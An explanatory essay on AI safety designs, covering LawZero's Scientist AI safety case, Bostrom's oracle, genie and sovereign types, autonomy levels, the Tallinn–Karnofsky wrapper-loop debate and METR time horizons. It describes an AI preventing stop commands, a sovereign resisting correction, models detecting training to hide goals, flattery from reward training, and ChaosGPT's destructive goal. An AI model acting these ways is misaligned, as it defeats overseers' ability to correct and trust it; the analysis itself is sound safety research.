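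The most important difference between Scientist AI and an ordinary language model is how they treat text. A language model learns to continue what people write. Bank chairmen nearly always write that their banks are sound, so a model that imitates them will too. Scientist AI would record only that a chairman said so on a certain date. It would treat "the bank is sound" as a separate statement, which nobody has observed directly, and estimate its probability from all the evidence.

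For example, suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing. The chairman would call it sound 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were about to fail. After he says so, the chance of failure is:

*(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.095*

The system treats his written assurance as evidence and lowers its estimate from 10% to 9.5%, without imitating him or assuming he is right.

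Bengio and colleagues also considered whether the system might adopt a theory with a hidden agenda. They argued that this is unlikely because the agenda would make the theory longer, and 10 extra bits would divide its starting weight by 1,024. This is a good reason to expect honest theories, but no computer can go through every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the calculation. The length penalty applies to the theories and does not directly prevent the network from developing a goal.

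For self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested asking the system about a hypothetical world in which it deletes its answer immediately. In the bank example this gives 0.1, the same answer as Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle, without erasing any real answers. The method works only if the hypothetical world is consistent with the system's information. If the system assigns that world zero probability, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and any answer would satisfy the training objective.

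Much of the design was still a research plan in 2025. The methods for generating theories had worked only in narrow fields with short theories, and nobody had shown that they could scale up. The short-term plan was therefore to adapt existing language models to estimate the risk that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and to block the action if that risk was too high.

### The safety case of 2026

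In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. Its main result so far is a theoretical argument for why training should not produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the argument in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

The argument requires that developers never reward or select the predictor because of the consequences of its answers, though they may train it to forecast those consequences. They train it on a fixed set of data and score it only on how close its forecasts come to the probabilities that the data support. This rules out the thumbs-up training that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It also rules out comparing several versions in real use and keeping the one with the most accurate forecasts, because that version might have done best by influencing events. Commercial developers would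 find it hard to give up such comparisons.

Bengio and colleagues call a stricter version of the rule consequence invariance. It requires that swapping two futures that are equally likely at the outset makes no difference to training. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's forecasts affect the direction. Because the rule treats up and down as mirror images, a predictor that satisfies it can't pull the number towards 10 from both sides. But the protection is only partial even in this simple case, because the predictor could still pull the number towards zero, which stays in the same place when up and down are swapped.

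Separate code selects which answers to release. For a forecast that affects events, it searches for a self-consistent figure, one that would still match the predictor's estimate after people had read it. For the bank, that figure is 0.5. The code then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the harm is a bank failure, the odds would rise ninefold, from 1:9 (10%) to 1:1 (50%), and the code could withhold the forecast. If several figures are self-consistent, the code can choose the safest, but its developers must state the criteria openly.

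This safeguard relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if the predictor consistently underestimates them. The paper's main theorem limits how likely training is to produce a predictor that is dangerous in this way:

*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

Untrained, randomly generated predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

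The proof is only a few lines long, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that all point the same way. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

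They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a real network's errors would probably not be independent. A predictor that failed to recognise flattery as harmful might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that blind spot, the share that approved every reply would be 1%. The argument is much stronger for harms that require many unrelated mistakes than for harms that one general misunderstanding could cause.

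Another objection is that the network might contain information that its answers leave out. One component of the design must write out the statements behind an answer, and the predictor estimates the probability of each one. This makes a false explanation harder to produce, because the probabilities have to be consistent with each other. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still contain beliefs that are never written out, and that the problem is only partly solved.

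The case also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, acknowledges these limits but also claims there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That claim is too strong, because a more accurate predictor is more useful to someone who wants to do harm, and the code that withholds risky forecasts also withholds some useful answers.

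The paper does not report on a trained Scientist AI. It specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished method. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

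LawZero has also published experiments on ordinary language models. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed one sentence of a text. They either switched off some of the signals, as developers sometimes do in training, or added random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training. This would matter most if the model had a goal to hide, so the result supports LawZero's reasons for wanting a predictor without such a goal. It does not show that Scientist AI would be such a predictor.

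Even a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out each answer and feed the results into the next question. Tallinn had raised this simple main loop with Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio and colleagues proposed using a second copy of the system to block dangerous requests, along with laws and security measures to stop people from removing that safeguard. LawZero is now working on agents built around the predictor.

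## Genies, sovereigns and Bostrom's comparison of the types

With an oracle, people take the actions. Anyone who builds an agent around an oracle has to decide how much the agent may do before it stops and waits for instructions. Bostrom's genie and sovereign are two answers to that question.

### The four types

A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad objectives in the world, possibly over a very long time.

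Suppose a city wants a new bridge. An oracle would answer questions about where to put it and how to build it. A genie would build it and then wait for the next command. A sovereign might have the ongoing task of keeping the city's traffic moving, and would build a bridge, close a road or change the bus timetable whenever that helped.

Bostrom defined a tool as a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour, such as a program that calculates the load on each beam in the engineers' bridge design. Karnofsky's slightly different definition depends on whether the program carries out the action it has chosen. A program that raises and lowers the bridge's barriers by a fixed rule is a tool by Bostrom's definition because it has no goal, but not by Karnofsky's, because it acts without waiting for anyone's approval.

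| Type | What it does | When it stops | What people decide | Safeguards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | After each answer | What to ask and what to do with the answer | Boxing, limited goals, comparing several oracles |
| Genie | Carries out commands | After each command | Each command | Limited goals in part, previews, work in stages; boxing only if it works in a confined space |
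| Sovereign | Pursues broad objectives | It has no set stopping point | Its objectives, before they switch it on | Getting its goals right the first time, a preview before launch |
| Tool | Computes a result or follows rules | Usually after each result | What to compute and whether to use it | Boxing, depending on the design |

The last column follows Bostrom's comparison. "Limited goals" stands for what he called domesticity, which means giving a system goals that keep its activities small in scale and narrow in scope.

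Comparing several systems to detect problems works better for oracles than for genies. Two honest oracles should agree on whether a bridge will stand, so disagreement suggests that something is wrong. Genies asked to build the bridge might start from opposite banks even if both were honest, so a difference between them would not suggest a problem.

### Blueprints, intentions and the stop command

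Boxing suits an oracle because only its answers have to leave the box. Bostrom also considered a boxed genie, which could build things only inside a sealed space, perhaps with explosives set to go off if anything breached the wall. He doubted that anyone could trust the wall to hold against a superintelligence with machinery and raw materials. Even if it held, the genie would offer little that an oracle couldn't, since an oracle could print a blueprint for people to inspect and build from. He thought the time and trouble a genie would save them hardly justified the weaker confinement.

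This argument works well for bridges, because engineers can finish and check the design before construction starts. It is weaker when the work depends on trial and error. A programmer who asks only for code gets untested code, whereas an agent on an isolated computer can run the code, read the errors and fix them.

Confined genies have become ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found descriptions of this kind of confinement for 9 of them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a virtual computer with limited network access. These agents show that a confined genie can be useful, but they are much weaker than the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind, so they don't show that confinement would hold against one.

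Bostrom also thought a genie should follow the intention behind a command instead of its literal wording. If the city asked for the cheapest bridge that could carry 2,000 cars an hour, a literal genie might leave out the footpath and build the bridge with stone taken from the cathedral. An oracle has less need to understand intentions, because the engineers would read its list of materials and see that the stone was to come from the cathedral.

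This is now an explicit requirement for some language models. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should also fill in missing details itself while controlling side effects.

The more a genie fills in what a command leaves unsaid, the more it resembles a sovereign. Bostrom imagined a sovereign that would behave much like a genie because its goal was to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given it if it had been one. He asked what anyone would gain by making a superintelligent genie wait for a command it could already predict.

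One answer is that a command can correct a wrong prediction. If a system predicts the city's wishes correctly 98% of the time, it will be wrong about 10 projects in 500, and a genie that waits for commands will not build those 10. Bostrom pointed out that the sovereign could ask when in doubt, but that doesn't help when it is confident and wrong. The two types differ little only if the predictions are almost perfect.

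A genie waits for new commands, but Bostrom thought this gave people much less chance to stop it than it seems to. A stop command works if the genie has made an innocent mistake, but not if carrying out the earlier command has become its final goal. Even a genie that could not disobey a new command might prevent anyone from giving one.

That is a serious point about the worst case, but people also need to stop systems for more ordinary reasons. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, some of them with its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps than others but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Being able to interrupt helps them even if it would not stop a system of the kind Bostrom feared.

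### Previews

Bostrom suggested a genie that would show the user the likely outcome of a command and ask for confirmation before starting. A sovereign could do the same, so a preview does not distinguish the two types.

Bostrom proposed building an oracle before a sovereign, solely to predict what the sovereign would do. People could look at forecasts of well-being at different dates or read the life stories of a few representative future inhabitants. If the future looked ruined, they could scrap the sovereign's code and try again.

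Bostrom thought previewing the outcome was prudent on balance, but saw a political drawback. Rival groups might accept a fair procedure before knowing its result, then reject it once they saw who had lost. He suggested giving the reviewer a simple veto that she could use only a few times before everyone abandoned the project.

A limit on vetoes also makes the reviewer less likely to approve a bad plan by chance. Suppose all of the designers' plans are bad, and each has a 10% chance of looking acceptable in a preview. If the reviewer sees only one plan, she has a 10% chance of approving it. If the designers can keep submitting plans until she approves one, the chance that she approves a bad plan rises to 27% within three attempts and 88% within twenty.

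Katja Grace, who wrote the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* in 2014, doubted that a genie's preview would help when it was most needed. A short preview can't cover the whole future, so the genie has to choose what to mention. If it understands people's values fairly well, any remaining flaw in its plan will probably be subtle, and they will notice it only if the genie points it out. The genie can do that only if it knows that something might bother them without being sure that it would. If it is wrong about their values and doesn't know how, it will leave the flaw out.

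Yudkowsky's example of the grandmother's music collection had raised the same problem. Grace's argument is strong against a preview that the system writes alone. A city council does better if it can ask its own questions about the bridge, because a member who swims in the river may ask about the bathing place, but this depends on someone thinking of the question.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some evidence on how carefully people read previews. It reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most single actions are routine, so people should approve nearly all of them, but Anthropic suspected that many users were approving them by reflex.

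A plan is closer to Bostrom's preview, and people evidently do push back on plans. The figures don't show how many rejected plans were harmful, or how many accepted plans had a flaw that nobody mentioned, which is what worried Grace.

### Equal power and the safety ranking

Bostrom argued that each type can imitate the others. A genie works as an oracle if people command it only to answer questions. An oracle can replace a genie by giving step-by-step instructions or by printing a genie's source code.

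Even an oracle that can only reply "yes" or "no" could do this. Someone could ask whether the first binary digit of the code is a zero, then the second, and so on. A one-megabyte program has 8 million binary digits, so at one question a second this would take about 93 days.

Bostrom concluded that the types differ as approaches to control, not in the power they ultimately make available. That is right, but for an oracle to imitate a genie or a sovereign, someone has to ask the 8 million questions, assemble the program and run it, and they can refuse at any point. With a genie or a sovereign, nobody has to take those steps.

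On control alone, Bostrom would have ranked the oracle safest, then the genie, then the sovereign. He thought the overall ranking was less clear because a genie, like an oracle, would give its operator great power, which the operator could misuse.

A sovereign, by contrast, could be designed to give no person or group special influence and to resist attempts to change its aims. Its designers could even define its goal as whatever is fairest, without knowing what that would involve. Rival groups might find such a goal easier to accept because none of them would know in advance how the outcome would affect them.

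Bostrom had another reason to hesitate about oracles and genies. An oracle may put an unusually high value on giving correct answers, and a genie on obeying individual commands. Neither goal exactly matches what the system's owners want from the future, and he thought it might be unwise to build in even a small mismatch.

The argument about power applies only if the system's builders are willing to give up power. A general who would use an oracle to seize a country would not build a neutral sovereign instead, although an honest government might build one to guard against its successors. A sovereign that resists hijacking may also resist its designers' attempts to correct their mistakes.

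Whether an oracle or a sovereign is safer depends partly on whether operators are more likely to abuse an oracle than designers are to get a sovereign's goals disastrously wrong. If the chance of abuse were 10% and the chance of a disastrous design error were 5%, the sovereign would be safer on those two risks alone. Nobody knows the true figures, and Bostrom left the ranking open. He described the genie as a compromise that in many ways shares the disadvantages of the other two.

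### Grace's two axes

Grace found that the four types roughly fit on two axes, goal-directedness and oversight. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences, rather than reacting to events or following rules whatever the consequences. Oversight is the extent to which people have a continuing say in what the system does.

| | Much oversight | Little oversight |
|---|---|---|
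| **Strongly goal-directed** | Genie | Sovereign |
| **Weakly goal-directed** | Tool, including an oracle without goals | "Autonomous tool" |

Her example of an autonomous tool was an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging books about them, without trying to become more efficient or bring about any particular result. She acknowledged that the fit was imperfect; for example, an oracle that is really a constrained agent belongs with the genies.

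The axes usefully separate independence from power. Grace noted, for example, that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

She regarded goal-directedness and oversight as rough substitutes, because a machine that gets less direction from people has to direct itself more. Oversight also takes time. Checking on a system once a day might take very little, but a system would be very slow if a person had to understand every decision it made about its own resources.

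### Seven systems that test the scheme

| System | Closest type | What the scheme leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Oracle and tool | Nothing important |
| Route planner | Tool | Whether a request for directions is a command |
| Trading program | Autonomous tool or small sovereign | How broad an objective has to be |
| Chat assistant | Oracle | What to call a product that also acts |
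| Coding agent given one task | Genie | How much one command may cover |
| Team of agents running for days | Genie, if it stops when the job is done | Whether to classify each agent or the whole team |
| Assistant trained to refuse some orders | Oracle or genie | Whose decisions count |

The calculator is both an oracle and a tool because Bostrom treated very narrow oracles as tools, and the overlap does no harm. "Tool" is also a better description of satellite navigation than "genie", because the driver still steers, unless the program also controls the car. A commenter under *Superintelligence 15* classed it as a genie, presumably because the driver tells it where to go.

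The same commenter classed automated trading systems as sovereigns. A program that buys a share whenever its price falls by 2% just follows a rule, so it is an autonomous tool on Grace's axes. A program that has learned whatever strategy makes the most money is more goal-directed and may trade all day without anyone approving its orders, but its objective is far narrower than Bostrom's definition of a sovereign requires. Neither Bostrom nor Grace offered a way to measure breadth, although it is much of the difference between managing a portfolio and running a city.

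Recent authors disagree about whether chat assistants are agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does not count a chatbot without memory as an agent, but classes an assistant with memory and access to other software as a "delegated agent". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats even a question-answering model as an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, because its text is a way of acting. The forecast that brought down a bank is an example of text alone affecting the world.

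Staufer and colleagues pointed out that a single chat window can now do anything from answering questions to acting on websites, so users may not realise which requests will have real consequences. Classifying each request therefore makes more sense than classifying the product.

Coding agents are the best modern example of a genie, because they receive a task, complete it and wait for the next one. But the term does not distinguish between small and large tasks. "Correct this spelling mistake" and "rewrite our payment system" are each one command, though the second may involve thousands of decisions that nobody reviews.

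Teams of agents make this harder. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) uses "agentic AI" for systems of several agents that work together on complex goals. Suppose a human manager gives one command to a coordinating agent, which then gives 25 commands to each of 40 other agents. Every agent waits for commands, as a genie should, but the manager gave only 1 of the 1,001 commands.

Vorwerck (2026) observes in *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Agents in such sessions may get almost as little oversight as a sovereign, even though they stop when the job is done.

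*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values of Anthropic's general-access Claude models. According to the law and security publication Lawfare, Claude, an AI assistant, may refuse instructions it judges sufficiently unethical, even from Anthropic. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes a passage under which Claude should be open about declining, like a conscientious objector.

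An assistant can refuse an order without becoming a sovereign, because it can then wait for another request. Bostrom listed genies that refuse commands if they predict a catastrophe. Refusals give some protection against a malicious operator, an advantage he had attributed to sovereigns. But they also give power to the company that trains the assistant and decides what it should refuse. His scheme describes what "the operator" controls, and has no obvious place for a user and a developer who control different things.

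In a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter reported that some people preferred what they saw as OpenAI's approach of making models obey orders. These people worried that Anthropic was training models to have long-term goals, which could lead a model to undermine human control for the greater good. This is largely the choice between a genie and a sovereign, described in different terms.

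### From types to levels of autonomy

"Oracle" has lasted best of Bostrom's four terms. *From AGI to ASI* uses it much as he did, for systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) extends it to systems that pursue a goal, edit files and search the web, which Bostrom would have called genies.

"Tool" now usually means a piece of software that an agent uses to act, such as a web browser, which is nearly the opposite of what Karnofsky meant. "Genie" and "sovereign" are much rarer in recent technical work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses only two classes, tools and actors. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades systems on four dimensions and profiles examples as different as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless cars.

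*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a scale that is easier to compare with Bostrom's types. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. In its running example, a user asks for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
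| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for the user's preferences and comments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The model and the software it can use are the same at every level. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, and developers can limit it without making the model less capable. This is close to Karnofsky's view that the same calculation could serve a tool or an agent, but the scale has several steps between tool and agent.

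The scale classifies the coding agent more precisely than Bostrom's types do. "Genie" covers both an agent that works alongside a programmer and one that works alone overnight, whereas the scale would put them at about levels 2 and 5. But the scale does not record when an agent's mandate ends, so an agent that writes one report without help and a sovereign that runs a city's traffic for thirty years are both at level 5.

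The scale also doesn't measure goal-directedness. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Autonomy is roughly the reverse of Grace's oversight axis. Agency differs from her other axis, which concerns whether preferences guide an agent's choices, because agency depends partly on what the agent can do.

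Among their 30 products, Staufer and colleagues placed assistants built mainly for chat at levels 1 to 3 of the scale and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business agents were at levels 1 or 2 while people were designing them, but often at levels 3 to 5 once in use. Some of these agents start work when an email arrives or a database changes, without a command from anyone. They have a standing mandate, so in that respect they are closer to sovereigns than to genies, even if the job is limited.

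An agent's level does not guarantee the controls that go with it. At level 5 the user is supposed to have an emergency off switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop 4 of the 30 agents, even though those 4 run autonomously. At level 4, safety depends on users reading what they approve, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that users who lose interest may approve actions without much thought.

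The autonomy levels are more useful than Bostrom's types for deciding how closely to supervise an agent. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) advises engineers to choose a level for each task and to ask what checks would justify it. Bostrom's types are more useful for deciding what mandate to give the agent. A company could record both the level at which an agent works and the event that ends its mandate, although an agent that handles every incoming email may have no such event.

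## Whether people keep tools as tools

Karnofsky's case for tools depends on people keeping them as tools. On 13 May 2011, the second day of their email exchange, Tallinn pointed out that it would take little to turn a tool into an agent.

### The wrapper loop

Tallinn imagined a machine that only answers questions, and a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it what to do. In Karnofsky and Tallinn's correspondence, his example is a master program that repeatedly asks which packets of data to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Such a wrapper loop needs only a few lines:

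```
1  goal = "as little oxygen in the atmosphere as possible"
2  repeat:
3      data = everything received from the internet so far
4      packets = tool(goal, data)
5      send(packets)
```

Line 4 is the same request a person would make to get a plan to read. Line 5 takes that person's place. Line 3 gives the tool the results of its last suggestion, so it can correct a plan that is going wrong. Nobody has to change the tool. Because the loop never ends, the whole system is a sovereign in Bostrom's terms. If line 2 made the system stop once it had met the goal and wait for another, it would be a genie.

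Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that this was a rather trivial extension, and Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He doubted that a program able only to send packets could accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. He knew the argument that a cleverer machine would find a way to overpower people, as people had found ways to kill elephants, and he thought this was also probably but not definitely correct.

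He also expected few people to try. He wrote that Google Maps would drive a car only if someone connected the car to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". It was certainly tempting, though not easy, since Google had announced seven months earlier that it was testing self-driving cars.

### Confidence, greed and software that never asks

In June 2011 Karnofsky gave Tallinn a more general reason for optimism. He said that people connect software to something that acts only when they are very confident it is safe.

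Others replied that a race for power would overcome this caution, because a team that built an agent could get ahead of a team that built a tool. Karnofsky answered in his 2012 critique that everyone knows it is dangerous to let a computer act before testing it thoroughly, so a programmer who does so to gain power is ignoring the danger out of greed. He argued that such a programmer would not use Friendly AI theory either, since adding it would slow the project down just as testing would. He concluded that the right protection was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

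This is a good argument about someone who knows the agent is unsafe, but it applies less well to a company that considers its agent safe enough to sell. Such a company has a commercial reason to care about the agent's goals, because customers won't pay for one that misreads their instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard and still publish long documents on how their models should behave. These documents are far from the mathematical theory the Singularity Institute wanted, but they show that competitors will use work on an AI's goals when it improves the product.

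Yudkowsky's examples of software that never asks permission, such as programs that allocate memory or trade shares, suggest a more ordinary reason: a person's advice often isn't worth the trouble of getting it. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he added that programmers mostly include a person where the machine still can't do part of the job. In some theorem-proving software, for example, a person suggests a route to the proof and the program follows it.

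Memory allocation fits Karnofsky's rule too, since engineers have good reason to trust it. Trading is a better test of the rule. Trading firms let programs act because they would lose the trade if they waited for a person, and they accept some risk in return. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent out many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

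### What a person in the loop costs

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes the fullest case that tools would not stay tools. It was first published in 2016 and later expanded. The first half of the argument is economic. People want results more than advice. For example, a driver asks for directions because she wants to reach her destination, and she would rather not drive at all.

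Gwern used Amdahl's law to show what a human reviewer costs. The law gives the overall gain when only one part of a process speeds up. If that part takes a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which the machine needs nine and a person spends one reviewing the result:

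| Machine's speed | Machine's time | Review | Total | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 54 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.4 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes | 12 times |

While the reviewer stays, the job can never become more than ten times faster, because she always works at the same speed. As the machine improves, her employer gains more by removing her.

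Tallinn had predicted on 25 May 2011 that groups with competing machines would try to minimise the time each machine spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, since he expected the first such machine to settle the contest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input.

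Gwern also argued that the human reviewer may stop being useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, the human grandmaster chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

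Chess is an unusually favourable case for this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A person who reviews a plan for a hospital may know less than the program about medicine but more about what the patients want. Speed also matters much less for some decisions. A city that will spend six years building a bridge loses little by studying the plan for a week. The economic pressure is therefore strongest on small, frequent decisions and weaker on the large, rare ones where Karnofsky had most reason to want a human reviewer.

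A tool can shape events through many small decisions even when people make each one themselves. Gwern's example was navigation software, which changes the traffic because so many drivers follow it. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route consists of a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 65 in all.

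An app then finds a side street of negligible length that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Everyone takes it, so each narrow road now takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Anyone who went back to a wide road would need 85. Each driver can check her route and correctly conclude that it is the fastest available, yet all 4,000 arrive 15 minutes later than before. Approving their own routes gives the drivers no control over the overall result.

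### Whether acting makes a system more capable

The second half of Gwern's argument concerns intelligence. A system that can choose its own data and computations should learn more from the same effort. For example, an engineer may know that the last of a program's 1,024 versions is faulty and want to find where the fault first appeared. If she must choose all her tests in advance, she has to test the other 1,023 versions to be sure of finding it. If she can choose each test after seeing the previous result, she can find it in ten tests by testing the middle version, discarding half the possibilities and repeating.

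Gwern found choices of this kind throughout modern AI. Networks learn which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. Gwern also gave what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose to only report, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

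Most of these choices happen inside the computer. A network that decides which words of a question to concentrate on is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense if it only displays its answer. This half of the argument shows that a good tool will make many decisions while it computes, and Bostrom saw a danger at that same stage. The argument supports letting a system act on the outside world in only one case, when the system needs information from that world, such as the result of an experiment. The proof also covers only capability, so it doesn't show that an agent able to do nothing would do so when it should.

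In a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared GPT models to forklifts. A person driving a forklift can lift more than the strongest athlete, although the forklift has no aims. Barak thought a GPT model could likewise supply intelligence to whoever used it, whether a human or another AI. He accepted that people would build useful agents. But he estimated that 99.9% of the computing power behind a system such as a GPT-based share trader would go into learning to predict text, and that it would need only a little further training and some instructions to make it trade.

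His reason was that a developer who wants to adjust a model 3.6 trillion times can't practically have it act and wait for a reward each time. At one second per action, one after another, this would take about 114,000 years. The model can instead learn from text that already exists.

Barak's argument supports Karnofsky's view that developers can separate intelligence from action, but it also supports Tallinn's view. If the layer that turns a predictor into an agent takes a thousandth of the total resources, a careful developer can leave it off, but almost anyone with access to the predictor can add it. A commenter on the post made this point, citing AutoGPT, an early agent built around a language model, and the competitive pressure to build more agents.

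The layer of reinforcement learning has since grown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed much of the expected progress in AI to this training. It predicted that gains would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Barak's figure helps explain why. If a developer spends 999 units on prediction and 1 on reinforcement learning, spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning barely changes the total cost. After three such increases, reinforcement learning takes 1,000 units, about half the total, and a fourth would make the whole project 5.5 times as expensive. By then agency would no longer be a thin layer, although it would still be built on prediction.

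### From text predictors to agents

In 2020 OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a program that returned a likely continuation of the text it was given. ChatGPT followed in late 2022. It answered questions and wrote documents, but people had to act on what it produced.

In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT. It prompted GPT-4 for the next step towards a user's goal, carried out that step using a web browser or the user's files, and gave the model the result. This was almost exactly how Tallinn's master program was meant to work. Within weeks an anonymous user was running a version called ChaosGPT, whose assigned goals included destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but did nothing more towards that goal.

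Tallinn was right that the loop was trivial and that someone would give it a terrible goal, but Karnofsky was also right to answer "not definitely", because the loop alone achieved very little. AutoGPT also often repeated itself or lost track when given ordinary tasks. It needed a model that could keep a long task on course and recover from mistakes.

That spring, commenters on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* disagreed about whether AI systems would become agents. One was surprised that models had become so general with so little agency. Another thought that developers would build agents by default unless they coordinated to prevent it, and promised to admit being very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people. Leading systems could do this in less than three years, which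 settled the question in the second commenter's favour.

Companies closed the gap by training models to act. They gave a model a task, such as repairing a program, let it try, and rewarded it if the repaired program passed its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works well there because a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

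### How much people delegate

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by the time a human expert needs, which may be very different from the time the agent takes.

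Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* gives a faster recent pace of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought this too cautious.

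The exact hours are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for more error in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

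METR's latest update appeared on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

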